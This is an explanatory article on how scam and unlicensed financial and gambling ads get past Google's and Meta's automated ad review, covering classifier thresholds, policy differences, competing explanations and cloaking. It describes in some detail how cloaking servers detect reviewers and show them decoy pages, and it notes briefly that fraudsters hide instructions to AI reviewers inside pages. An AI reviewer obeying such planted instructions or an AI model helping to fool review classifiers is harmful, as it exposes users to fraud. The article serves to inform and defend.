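# How advertisers get banned financial and gambling ads past automated review

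## How platforms review ads for financial products and gambling

Ad review is the automated and human checks an online platform makes on an ad before and while it runs. Google reviews the ads it sells on its search engine and YouTube, and Meta reviews those on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Advertisers submit ads themselves through a web form, in numbers too large for staff to read, so software has to make most of the decisions. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025.

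Ads for investments, loans, cryptocurrency and gambling are hard for automated review software to judge. Fraudsters often pose as investment firms, and even genuine products are often legal only from certain sellers and in certain countries. A platform can review a shoe ad mostly by working out whether the offer is genuine, but for a casino ad it also has to know who is selling and where the customers live.

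Many banned ads still get through. Meta staff estimated in December 2024 that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which are ads with clear signs of fraud. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the estimate from internal documents in 2025, in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes have republished. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view" of how the company handles fraud.

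### One investment ad, from account to re-review

Ads for contracts for difference (CFDs) in the United Kingdom are a useful example because Google accepts them under certain conditions and Meta bans them. A CFD pays the difference between an asset's price when a trade opens and its price when the trade closes, so the customer gains or loses on the price movement without owning the asset.

The company first opens an advertising account or hires an agency that runs one for it. At this stage the platform may verify the ad buyer's identity (advertiser verification). In some countries, nearly all ads now come from verified buyers. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* puts the share at 98% for ads seen in Australia in 2025. Meta asks for extra verification when an advertiser behaves suspiciously or sells something that scammers favour, according to its *Introduction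 to the Advertising Standards*. For financial products aimed at Britain, Google also checks authorisation against the register of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, according to its *Financial Services Verification*.

Next the company submits the ad. It supplies the creative (the text, images or video), a landing page for people who click, a target audience and a bid. Review starts automatically. Google checks the headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination, and Google's *About the ad review process* gives one business day as the usual time. Meta lists much the same components, plus the targeting, and typically finishes within 24 hours. Some ads no longer wait even that long. By the end of 2025 Google reviewed most Responsive Search Ads instantly and blocked harmful ones at submission, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever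 see them*. (In that format the advertiser writes several headlines and descriptions, and Google's software combines them.)

Ad review software consists largely of classifiers, which are models that score how likely an ad or advertiser is to break a rule. Google has described its own as "modeled on human reviewers' decisions", so they learn from people's decisions on earlier ads. Besides the ad itself, Google's current system weighs the account's age, patterns in its behaviour and the activity of its campaigns, Search Engine Land reported, while older systems relied more on keywords and fixed rules. Google also uses user complaints, consumer reviews, and warnings and rulings from regulators (Google, 2025). A new account that starts spending heavily on CFD ads can therefore score badly even if the ad's wording is harmless.

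People review a minority of cases. Google flags ads that need "a more nuanced determination" for trained operators and analysts, and Meta uses manual review "in some instances". Neither description gives the share of ads that people review.

If the CFD ad passes review at Google, it is marked "Eligible (limited)" instead of the ordinary "Eligible", which restricts where and when it can appear, according to Google's *Apply to advertise restricted financial products*. If the ad fails, Google names the policy it broke and explains what the advertiser can do next. An advertiser on either platform can appeal, or edit the ad and resubmit it. Honest firms need this feedback because classifiers make mistakes, but dishonest firms can also use it to learn roughly what will pass review.

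An ad that passes review must then win an auction against other advertisers' ads before the platform shows it. Reuters found that Meta's systems calculate, before the bidding, the odds that each advertiser is engaged in fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if those odds reach 95%. Below that level, an advertiser that Meta rates as a probable fraudster can still run ads, but it pays a penalty bid, a higher price than an unsuspected advertiser would pay for the same space. Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after its launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

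Meta's personalisation system picks ads based on a user's interests, and staff noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

Users can report an ad once it is running. Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, but that ratio doesn't show what share of reports led to action. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. These concerned messages, so they are only indirect evidence about ads. In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly "Scammiest Scammer" report on the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later, one of them advertising unlicensed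 online casinos. Meta took both down after Reuters asked about them.

Both companies also reserve the right to review a running ad again at any time. If they find a violation, they take down the ad and sometimes block the account. For breaches of its finance rules, Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account. According to a 2024 Meta document, a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it. According to other documents, some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

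### Scores, thresholds and errors

A platform blocks an ad or bans an advertiser when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold the platform has chosen. Any threshold can produce false positives, which are permitted ads or honest advertisers that get blocked, and false negatives, which are banned ads or fraudulent advertisers that get through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

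The base rate, the share of submitted ads that break the rules, strongly affects how bad the errors look. The invented example below has 100,000 ads, 1% of them scams, and a classifier that catches 80% of the scams and wrongly blocks 1% of the other ads.

| | 1,000 scam ads | 99,000 permitted ads |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 990 (false positives) |
| Let through | 200 (false negatives) | 98,010 |

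Suppose a classifier reviews 100,000 ads, 1% of which are scams, and blocks 80% of the scams and 1% of the legitimate ads. It blocks 800 scams and 990 legitimate ads, so about 55% of the ads it blocks are legitimate. If 10% of the ads are scams, the same classifier blocks 8,000 scams and 900 legitimate ads, and the legitimate share falls to about 10%. The same model with the same threshold can therefore block mostly legitimate ads in one category and mostly scams in another, which is a good reason for platforms to consider facts about the account as well as the ad.

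### Bans, restrictions and national law

The rules that these classifiers enforce come in different kinds, and the kind decides what a reviewer needs to know.

The simplest rule is an outright ban. Google and Meta both ban ads for scams and for binary options, which are bets that pay a fixed sum or nothing. Google's *Unreliable claims* also rules out "get rich quick" schemes and guaranteed returns. The two companies' other bans differ. Google's *Financial products and services* bans ads for credit repair services, personal loans due in under 61 days and, in the United States, personal loans with an annual percentage rate of 36% or more. Meta's *Financial and Insurance Products and Services* bans ads for payday loans, contracts for difference (CFDs), initial coin offerings (sales of new cryptocurrencies to raise money) and any loan due within 90 days. That includes 75-day loans, which Google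 allows if they meet its other conditions.

A reviewer can in principle enforce an outright ban by checking what the ad and its landing page offer, but fraudsters can stay outside the ban's wording. Police in Singapore once gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Reuters reported that Meta staff concluded only 23% broke the company's rules and the others "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The scams that broke no rule included offers of 80% off a designer brand, fake concert tickets and job ads from impostors of large technology companies. Even a classifier that applied Meta's written policy perfectly would have approved them. In another case, staff found $250,000 of crypto scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag it. Stone said Meta removed the ads for other reasons.

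Platforms accept restricted ads only from sellers with permission, or only for some audiences. Meta's *Cryptocurrency products and services*, for example, requires cryptocurrency exchanges to have a recognised licence and written permission from Meta. Meta accepts investment ads aimed at the United States only from verified brokerages and licensed financial advisers, and it refuses ads that invite people to continue by direct message. Google restricts ads for CFDs, debt services and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. The same restricted ad can therefore be allowed from one seller and banned from another that lacks permission.

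Some bans apply only in certain countries, so changing a single targeting setting can make a lawful ad unlawful. Google accepts ads for cryptocurrency exchanges in Canada from firms registered there as money services businesses, while in the European Union it requires authorisation under the bloc's crypto-asset regulation. Gambling rules vary more. Under the April 2025 version of Google's policy, the only gambling ads it accepted in Italy were for state-run lotteries, while in France a licensed betting site could advertise if it used a .fr address and displayed a warning about excessive gambling. Google also bans ads for physical casinos in some countries, and in November 2025 it added Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia, among others, to that list, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Prohibits Offline Gambling Ads In More Countries*.

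Google expects advertisers "to do their own research" on local rules. In *Online Gambling and Games*, Meta disclaims responsibility for how authorised accounts comply with gambling law.

### Google and Meta side by side

The table shows the two companies' 2026 rules for CFDs and online gambling. Google's CFD rules come from the section on complex speculative products in its *Financial products and services*. Its gambling requirements come from the text quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Gambling Certification Applications & Standards Update On 8/26* (2026).

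| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| CFDs: who may advertise | Licensed providers and aggregators with Google's certification | Nobody |
| CFDs: where | 42 listed locations, including the UK; not the United States | Nowhere |
| Online gambling: permission | Certification, with a local licence for every region targeted and a separate application for each country | Authorisation of the ad account, with evidence of a licence or other proof that the activity is lawful in the territory |
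| Online gambling: where | Only in countries where Google permits it | Wherever lawful, except 19 unsupported markets such as India, Indonesia and Thailand |
| Gambling affiliates and comparison sites | Allowed if they link only to operators licensed in the region | Same authorisation as for operators |
| Minors | No targeting of minors; age warning on the site | No targeting of under-18s |

Meta's rule on contracts for difference (CFDs) is easier to enforce than Google's. Meta bans all CFD ads, whoever the seller is, so a classifier only has to recognise the product. Google allows CFD ads from certified advertisers, so it must also check whether the account holds a certificate for the country the ad targets.

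Google rejects gambling ads in any country it hasn't approved. Meta did the same until July 2025, when it replaced its list of permitted markets, which included Argentina, Bulgaria and France, with a list of prohibited ones, according to SBC News' *Meta policy update marks no-go zones for gambling ads* (2025). In a country on neither company's list, Google therefore rejects a casino's ads, while Meta can approve them if the casino shows that its business is lawful there.

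Google's rules also depend on how the ad reaches the page. During 2026, it tightened its rules for Google Ads, its main system for advertisers. Since March, accounts seeking to advertise online gambling have had to show "good policy health", and in September Google extended this requirement to every category of gambling and games, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. Google loosened its rules for Authorized Buyers, a separate channel where other firms' software bids for advertising space on websites. PPC Land reported that Google would drop the certification step for gambling ads there in 37 markets from 10 August. The UK check on financial advertisers also does not cover Authorized Buyers.

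### Who tries to get past review

Fraud rings have the most to gain from a single ad that runs. They seek deposits or card details and deliver nothing, so they can spend almost everything a victim pays on more ads. Reuters reported that four fraudulent campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing the company $67 million a month in advertising revenue. Rings expect to lose accounts and plan for it. Meta's rules address this by forbidding advertisers to run the same violating ad across several accounts or to open new accounts after a restriction. Some rings get their access through agencies. Meta staff believed that about a quarter of all ads for scams and banned products on its platforms came from China, where agencies sell access to foreign audiences. They calculated that such ads accounted for about 19% of the company's Chinese revenue in 2024.

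An unlicensed casino may run a working site and pay out winnings, but it lacks permission to operate where its players live. By advertising there anyway, it gains customers who may keep betting for years, and it avoids the cost and duties of a licence. Its ads need not contain false statements, but it tries to look like an approved operator, and Google's certification rules suggest how. Under its *Update to Gambling and Games Policy* (2026), Google refuses certificates to sites that are on free hosting platforms, have no association with gambling or use addresses the advertiser does not own. It also penalises manager accounts, which agencies use to run many clients' advertising, if large numbers of the accounts under them break the gambling rules while relying on a certificate. Google probably has this rule because certified accounts were running gambling ads that the certificate did not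 cover.

Brokers and casinos pay affiliates for each customer they bring in, and the affiliates write and place their own ads. An affiliate who promises easy profits gets more sign-ups. If the platform notices, it removes the affiliate's account first, and the broker keeps the customers. Meta and Google try to prevent this by treating the affiliate's site as part of the product. Meta requires authorisation for any landing page that promotes gambling, even if nobody can place a bet on it. Google accepts licensed CFD aggregators but refuses affiliate sites with broker reviews and sites that offer trading signals or tips.

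The last group is lawful sellers of restricted products, whose position is more sympathetic. A CFD broker with full authorisation from the British regulator cannot buy an ad on Facebook. A lender whose loans run for 75 days has the same problem, and a casino with a licence in one country may see easy customers across the border. These firms want ordinary business, often from people they could legally serve if they could reach them, and they are tempted to describe the product as something milder, such as financial education. A firm with a licence, a brand and years of account history cannot easily start again under another name, so warnings and temporary restrictions can work on it. False positives also hurt this kind of advertiser most.

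## Three explanations of why banned ads still run

Google and Meta blame criminals who adapt quickly, and expect better AI to solve the problem. Former Meta staff, two US senators and the lawyers suing Meta believe the company detects much of the fraud and tolerates it because the ads bring in revenue. Consumer groups and several regulators think review will keep failing until platforms know who is advertising and have a legal duty to act.

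### Detection has not caught up

Meta describes its opponent as an industry. "Scammers are constantly evolving their tactics — and so are we," the company wrote in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). According to The Record, a Meta official told reporters that the organisers "recruit workers, train them in social-engineering techniques" and run campaigns on several platforms at once. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) says 300,000 people work in scam compounds, many of them victims of trafficking. An operation of that size can keep submitting ads until one passes, then copy it until it stops working.

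Google describes the problem in much the same way. Mir's *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025* quotes Keerat Sharma, who runs ad safety there, as saying that "scammers are very quick to find new things that they can experiment with." Generative AI lets a scam ring cheaply produce a new face, voice and sales pitch for each attempt.

Both companies expect AI to help the defence too. A fraudster could get past a keyword filter by rewording the offer, but Google says its latest models "better understand intent" and keep its defences "one step ahead". Sharma gave the example of a scammer who quickly builds a new website. The site has almost no reputation and its wording resembles other scams. Neither fact proves much alone, but together they can justify a block. Google's checks used to take seconds or even minutes, but they are now instant, so it can refuse many text ads while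 the advertiser is still writing them. In Meta's tests, facial recognition more than doubled the number of fake celebrity ads the company could detect and remove.

Meta and Google say their enforcement is improving. Meta reported in December 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Google says it wrongly suspended 80% fewer advertisers in 2025 than in 2024. Google's drop could reflect real progress, but a higher threshold for suspending advertisers would also have reduced wrongful suspensions, and Google gave no comparable figure for the fraudulent advertisers it missed.

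Meta also responds to the charge that it profits from fraud by arguing that scams "undermine trust in our entire advertising ecosystem" and that its business depends on that trust.

### Platforms tolerate the ads

In a U.S. Senate letter (2025), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley asked two federal regulators to investigate Meta. They wrote that the company had made "conscious choices based on business considerations" and called its penalty bids a "scam tax".

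Their argument holds only if Meta knew about the fraud and could have stopped more of it. The best evidence for both is in the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished. Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had already flagged. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the banned ads' share of Meta's revenue from China by about half, to 9%. After Meta disbanded the team, the share climbed back to about 16% by mid-2025. Meta spokesman Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

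Rob Leathern, a senior director at Facebook until 2020, told Reuters that the levels of abuse were "not defensible". He said in another interview, which Lazarus reported in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (2025), that "there are ways to make it lower". He suggested measuring how often each advertising agency's clients break the rules and dropping agencies that stay above a set level. This seems a strong point, because Meta could act on an agency's bad record over a whole quarter without having to be certain about any single ad.

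The lawyers suing Meta go further. Santa Clara County Counsel Tony LoPresti, who is suing on behalf of Californians, alleges that Meta "has put in place systems and tools to ensure it profits" from scammers, according to Renne Public Law Group, one of the firms assisting him. In BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), Avi Josefson, a lawyer at another of the firms, said that Meta "actively participates in creating" scam ads through its AI tools. When Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, placed test ads for a fake investment scheme, Meta's software offered to improve them with AI. In a separate suit, Tech Justice Law argues that Meta's advertising model "not only permits but incentivizes scam ads". Meta says it will fight the Santa Clara suit, Quartz (2026) reported.

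Leathern agrees with Meta that fraud damages trust and eventually hurts the business. They disagree about whether Meta will give up revenue now to protect that trust. Meta acknowledges in its filings to investors that its work against illicit ads does "adversely affect our revenue", so it has already given up at least some revenue.

The tolerance explanation rests almost entirely on evidence about Meta. Meta staff concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Tolerance might account for that difference, but the leaked documents are weak evidence about why Google also runs banned ads.

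### Review lacks facts that no ad contains

Thirteen consumer groups found financial scams widespread on Meta, TikTok and Google, according to *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC). BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, called the problem "a systemic issue concerning several large online platforms".

The platforms all make it easy for a stranger to buy an ad. For most ads on Meta, a customer needs only an account, which takes a name, a birth date, and an email address or phone number, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management. If Meta doesn't verify those details, someone whose account is banned can open another. Even a perfect classifier would then have to keep catching the same advertisers.

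Check My Ads, a nonprofit that campaigns on online advertising, wants platforms to verify every advertiser before its first ad runs, under "know your customer" rules like those that apply to banks. According to Newsroom America's *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026), the group says platforms have no common standard for verification, so scammers move from one platform to the next.

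A casino can prove who it is and still have no licence in the country where it advertises, so the platform also needs to check that it is authorised. Sharma said that Google might need only street photographs to verify a flower shop, but for an online-only bank it "may need to seek documentation from a financial regulator".

Supporters of this explanation want the law to require platforms to verify advertisers, because a platform that can do so may choose not to. Meta staff wrote in 2024 that know-your-customer policies were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". But Reuters found that the company had adopted a "reactive only" stance, under which it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it, as Taiwan's now does. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

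Regulators tend to hold a milder version of this view. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) calls for "effective processes to know who is behind advertisements", along with better detection and better training for human reviewers. The Commission evidently thinks that content review can improve, even if it is not enough on its own. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

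The companies have meanwhile moved closer to their critics' position. Sharma said that verified advertisers already account for more than 90% of the ads people see on Google. Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. The companies and their critics still disagree about how much verification achieves and whether platforms would do it properly without a law.

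### How all three can be true of one ad

Suppose a fraud ring advertises a fake investment fund on a platform that bans advertisers at a fraud score of 95%. The ring's real website would score 97%, but the ring disguises it and scores 80%. The platform charges the ring more to run the ad but doesn't block it. A month later, after many complaints, the platform bans the account, and the ring opens another under a new name. Better detection would have exposed the disguise, a threshold of 80% or lower would have stopped the ad despite the disguise, and an identity check might have kept the ring from coming back.

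Many of those involved combine the explanations. Leathern says, as the companies do, that AI has made plausible fraud far easier to produce. He also led Facebook's introduction of identity checks for political advertisers in 2018 and expected the company to extend them to other advertisers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs plans to broaden its verification rules and has told Meta to protect users "instead of prioritizing its profits".

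The disagreement is over which change would remove the most banned ads. If the main obstacle is detection, governments could reasonably give the companies time to improve their models. If it is that companies tolerate the ads, better models will help less than penalties large enough to make tolerating them unprofitable. If reviewers lack essential facts, even a well-meaning company with excellent models will keep approving ads it should refuse.

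### The questions on which they part

Some advertisers use cloaking, showing reviewers harmless content while users get the real ad or landing page. Reuters reported that Propellerfish, a consultancy hired by Meta, found Chinese firms selling tools that make fraudulent ads look innocent. If most banned ads get through this way, and platforms can't readily obtain the version users see, the detection explanation is more likely. Tolerance is more likely if most run without any disguise. The case for identity checks is stronger if cloaking still works after every improvement in page review but the same rings fail when they have to prove who they are.

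Horwitz's test is a small piece of evidence for tolerance. His ads openly offered a 10% weekly return and reached more than 20,000 users. But he placed them through agency accounts to which Meta gave special protection, so the same ads might have fared worse from an ordinary account.

**Can classifiers withstand disguised content?** Fraudsters also alter the ad itself so that people understand the offer but a classifier scores it as harmless. A fair test would measure a new model's performance after fraudsters had time to adapt to it. If the model still caught most of their ads, the companies' optimism would be justified. If small changes kept defeating each new model, platforms would need evidence that fraudsters can't alter by editing an ad, such as a regulator's licence records. If classifiers already flagged the disguised ads and platforms ran them anyway, platforms' tolerance of the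 ads would be the better explanation.

The published evidence is limited. Meta's facial recognition result came from its own testing, and the company didn't say what share of fake celebrity ads it was catching beforehand. When a questioner asked Sharma whether Google could detect deepfakes of lesser-known people, he answered, "that's a maybe for now".

An unlicensed casino can copy a licensed competitor's ad almost word for word, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from the ad whether it is legal. Better detection might be enough if a classifier could reliably tell the two apart using only the ads and landing pages. Otherwise, the platform would need licence records, however good its model became. Evidence that a platform already had those records, knew the casino was unlicensed and still ran the ad would point to tolerance of banned ads.

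**Do identity checks work?** The missing-facts explanation predicts that scam ads will fall when a country requires verification, and that they won't move to other countries. If fraudsters pass the checks with forged documents or borrowed accounts, Stone's caution that verification is no silver bullet looks right. Propellerfish found that fraudsters were already using AI to produce fake documents in case Meta asked for them. A clear success would also support the tolerance explanation if the platform had expected that success but held back because of the cost.

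The most useful evidence would be the scores that classifiers gave to the scam ads that ran. If most scored low, the classifiers failed to recognise them, which favours the detection explanation. If most scored high but just under the enforcement threshold, the platform suspected the advertisers and let them continue.

Even then, the motive might be caution. If the scores are accurate and a platform bans everyone who scores exactly 80%, one in five of the advertisers it bans will be honest, and the bans will seriously harm them. Tolerance becomes the better explanation if the platform also refuses to act when bans would harm few honest advertisers but lose it a lot of revenue. If the problem is missing facts, fewer advertisers should fall into this doubtful middle range once they have to show who they are and what licences they hold.

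Google and Meta mostly publish the number of ads they remove. That number rises when detection improves, but also when fraudsters submit more ads. Prevalence, the share of ads shown to users that break the rules, would be a much better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives prevalence figures for nudity and graphic violence but only removals for scam ads, though Meta promises fuller data later. Platformer noted in *Meta has a scam problem* (2025) that no platform publicly reports how prevalent scams are.

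If banned ads became less common each time a platform introduced a better model, that would support the companies. If they declined mainly when regulators threatened action, and increased again once regulators lost interest, that would support the senators. A lasting decline only in countries that require verification would support the consumer groups.

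## Showing reviewers one page and users another

Cloaking gives the reviewer the wrong thing to judge. A fraud ring with a fake investment fund prepares two pages, the real sales pitch and something dull such as a recipe blog, and its web server chooses which one each visitor gets. When the platform fetches the landing page for review, the server sends the recipes. The classifier scores them as harmless, and it is right. A perfect classifier would approve the ad too, because it never receives the fraudulent page. (Fraudsters can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a page, but then the reviewer at least has the page.)

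Better models help against cloaked ads only once the platform has obtained the page that users see. In *A new way we're helping others track frauds and scams online*, Richardson (2024), Google's vice president for trust and safety, listed landing-page cloaking among five recent scam trends.

### A swap after approval, or a choice at each visit

In the simplest form of cloaking, the fraudster submits an innocent ad, waits for approval and then replaces the ad or its landing page. This used to work because most platforms checked an ad only once, according to *Digital Disguise* (Waters and Superczynski-Matthies, 2025), which was written for HUMAN, a company that sells protection against malicious ads. Platforms responded with manual reviews and alerts for changed files. After a swap, everyone gets the fraudulent page, including the reviewer, so a second visit is enough to expose it.

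Newer cloaking software chooses which page to show at each visit. A reviewer who returns a week later sees the same harmless page of recipes, and so does a colleague who follows up a complaint. Repeat checks achieve little unless the reviewer looks like a customer.

Some fraudsters also randomize when the malicious version appears. Waters and Superczynski-Matthies describe ads that show it in only a small percentage of sessions. If that share is 2%, a reviewer whom the software can't tell from a customer has an 18% chance of seeing the fraud at least once in ten visits, and would need 114 visits for a 90% chance. But the fraudster also loses 98% of the visitors.

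A platform can't ban every page that varies by visitor without also banning honest sites, which may send phones a simpler layout or show foreign customers another language. Advertisers also use a Google setting called a tracking template to route clicks through measurement services before the landing page. Richardson reports that scammers use the same setting to send people to pages with fake virus warnings.

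### How a server recognises a reviewer

A web server can check a visitor's details before it sends a page. The network address indicates a country and whether the connection belongs to a home, a phone company or a data centre. The browser also identifies itself and often the page the visitor came from. Other checks run after the page has loaded. The page may wait for a click or set a puzzle before it shows its real content. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of research on malicious web addresses, describes existing detection systems as vulnerable to both kinds of check.

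People sell lists of reviewers' network addresses. *Cloak of Visibility*, a 2016 study by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them Google staff, describes one list of 54,166 addresses belonging to search engines and other crawlers. Its seller charged $350 a year and updated it twice a day. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies.

The server can show the decoy page after finding a single sign that a visitor is a reviewer, so reviewers have to resemble ordinary users in every respect it checks. But strict checks also turn away customers. The longer blocklist blocked some internet providers entirely because security companies' crawlers used them, so ordinary subscribers of those providers would have seen the decoy too.

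Much of this filtering is crude. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, which are ready-made fake websites for stealing passwords and card details. 46% of the kits blocked visitors whose addresses were on a list, and 126 kits used practically the same list. Another 22% had no evasion. The methods barely changed between 2020 and 2023.

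Someone had already found these kits, though, so the sample probably leaves out the best-hidden ones. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, cite an earlier count that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 kits. The estimates evidently depend a lot on which kits researchers can get and what they count as cloaking.

### What Google's researchers measured in 2016

Invernizzi and colleagues obtained ten cloaking packages, priced from $167 to $13,188, and worked out how each package determined which page to show a visitor. The packages differed in sophistication but relied on much the same signals. The researchers then built a crawler to defeat the packages.

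The crawler visited each page three times under each of 11 profiles. Some profiles openly identified themselves as Google, while others imitated a person at home or on a phone. Software then compared the text, layout, images and redirects that came back. Repeat visits under the same profile showed how much a page changed anyway, so that a news site whose front page changes often wouldn't be mistaken for a fraud. A classifier then learned how much difference between profiles was suspicious.

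The team tested the classifier on 94,946 labelled web addresses: 75,079 popular websites, which they presumed honest, and 19,867 shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. It was 95.5% accurate, but labelling every page honest would have scored 79%, so the results for each group are more useful. It caught 82.0% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest ones. The classifier probably did slightly better than these two figures suggest, because some of the counterfeit shops did not cloak and some of the popular sites carried cloaked ads.

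As with scam ads in general, the practical effect of these error rates depends on the base rate. If 1 page in 1,000 is cloaked, the classifier flags about 9 of the 999 uncloaked pages and at most 1 cloaked page. A platform that blocked every flagged page would block roughly nine honest advertisers for each fraudster. The table applies the same error rates to three different mixes of pages.

| Mix of pages | Cloaked pages per 1,000 | Cloaked pages flagged | Honest pages flagged |
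|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Ads on high-risk keywords, 2016 | 49 | 40 | 9 |
| The study's test set | 209 | 171 | 7 |

The middle row comes from the study's second stage, in which the team ran the classifier on 20,506 ads aimed at phone users. It flagged 4.9% of them as cloaking against Google's crawler. At the error rates from the test set, the number of ads wrongly flagged would almost exactly equal the number of cloaked ads missed, so 4.9% is a fair estimate for that group. It doesn't apply to Google's ads in general, because the team had picked these ads by keywords that fraudsters favoured, such as the names of weight-loss supplements and popular apps. The researchers didn't track what happened to the ads afterwards, so they didn't claim that Google had failed to catch them.

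About four in five flags on pages like those in the middle row are correct, which is enough to justify an urgent human check and perhaps a temporary block.

Checking flagged pages a second time should also help. Many of the false positives came from sites that changed between visits or failed to load properly, and these problems seldom happen twice. If the errors were completely independent, acting only on pages flagged twice would cut the honest pages flagged from 9 in 1,000 to fewer than 1 in 10,000, while still catching two thirds of the cloaked pages. Real errors are not completely independent, so the gain would be smaller.

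### The market since then

Cloaking is now available as a subscription with a dashboard. In *1Campaign*, Kelley (2026) of the security vendor Varonis describes a service built to get fraudulent ads past Google's review. Its developer has maintained it for more than three years. The service gives every visitor a fraud score from 0 to 100 and blocks those who look like scanners. Customers can also restrict a campaign to chosen countries and devices.

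In one cryptocurrency campaign that Kelley examined, the software had let through 10 of 1,676 visitors. He takes the 99.4% block rate as evidence that such tools are good at excluding security companies. That is plausible, since a fraudster who pays for each click could hardly afford to turn away so many real customers. But the dashboard doesn't identify the visitors, so some of those blocked may have been ordinary people whom the software misjudged, and some of the ten let through may have been researchers.

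Other fraudsters adapt ordinary marketing software. Advertisers use trackers to measure which ads bring in customers and to send different visitors to different pages, and fraudsters can use the same software for cloaking by adding a few routing rules. The security vendors Infoblox and Confiant studied the misuse of Keitaro, a popular tracker, over four months from October 2025. They found about 15,500 domains in malicious use, with investment scams the largest category, according to Infoblox's *Inside Keitaro Abuse* (2026). Infoblox's *No Reach, No Risk* (2026) reports that eight of the roughly 30 malicious advertising groups Confiant was following used Keitaro for cloaking or routing.

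Infoblox's *Patterns, Pirates, and Provider Action* (2026) describes one operator that sent visitors to online casinos only if they fit its targeting rules. Nearly all of those visitors were using Android phones in Germany or Windows computers in the United States or Switzerland. Everyone else reached either a decoy that closely imitated the website of a small mobile games company or a harmless Google page. A reviewer checking from Ireland would have seen the games company decoy. This method suits gambling ads well because honest casinos also have good reasons to treat visitors differently by country.

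Pressure on the suppliers has had some effect. After Infoblox reported more than a hundred domains to the tracker's maker, the maker cancelled the accounts of over a dozen groups. But Infoblox also found many fraudsters running illicit copies of the tracker, which have no customer account for the maker to cancel.

In February, Meta sued an advertiser in Vietnam (Meta, 2026). Meta says the advertiser used cloaking to offer cheap branded goods, then repeatedly charged people's cards for items that never arrived. The suit targets a user of cloaking software and leaves the software's seller in business. Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners over services that included renting out trusted accounts to help clients evade enforcement.

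The advertising network PropellerAds says cloaking accounted for 1,311 account suspensions in 2025, or 78.2% of the total, according to CMOtech UK's *Cloaking drives surge in PropellerAds ad safety blocks* (2026). This is weak evidence of how common cloaking is, because the network is reporting on itself and the figure covers only advertisers it caught and suspended.

### Disguises that a platform could see through

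Some misleading ads don't depend on recognising the reviewer. *The Scam Ad Machine*, a 2026 investigation by the security vendor Gen, describes several. It puts scams at roughly a third of ads approved on Meta in the UK and EU.

In one, the ad displays the name of a well-known shop but the click leads to an unrelated site. Gen found that the data Meta supplies to outside researchers may contain only the displayed name, which makes the trick hard for them to detect automatically. Another kind of ad contains many links, most of them to real products on sites such as Amazon and eBay, and one to a scam. Fraudsters also put a harmless thumbnail on a video that promotes something else. Sometimes Meta had flagged one version of a web address while a close variant stayed active. (Gen also found text altered to confuse software.)

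Fraudsters who use these tricks also run many ads, each briefly and on a small budget, so that some reach their audience before anyone removes them. Gen saw Meta take down one copy of an ad while identical copies kept running, sometimes in the same advertiser's account.

Gen sells protection against scams and studied Meta from outside, so its account of how Meta's moderation works is partly guesswork. But Gen seems right that a platform could follow every link in an ad to its final page. A scammer could cloak that page too, but the displayed name would often still not match the destination. When ads like these run, the platform probably didn't check everything it could have. It may have judged the checks too expensive, or it may have tolerated the ads.

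Some successful fraudsters hardly cloak at all. Infoblox describes one group that targets older and poorer Americans with fake debt relief and benefits and relies on looking like ordinary marketing, and another that has run investment scams since at least 2021 and very rarely cloaks. Cloaking therefore can't explain all the banned ads that get through, and the companies' explanation that fraudsters hide too well to be caught fits some groups much better than others.

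### Looking like a customer

The most direct defence is a crawler that looks like a victim to the server. Nakano and colleagues built one that makes a plain first visit and then searches a database for similar scams. A language model then proposes a country, connection and browser settings for the second visit, based on which kinds of visit succeeded or failed in those cases.

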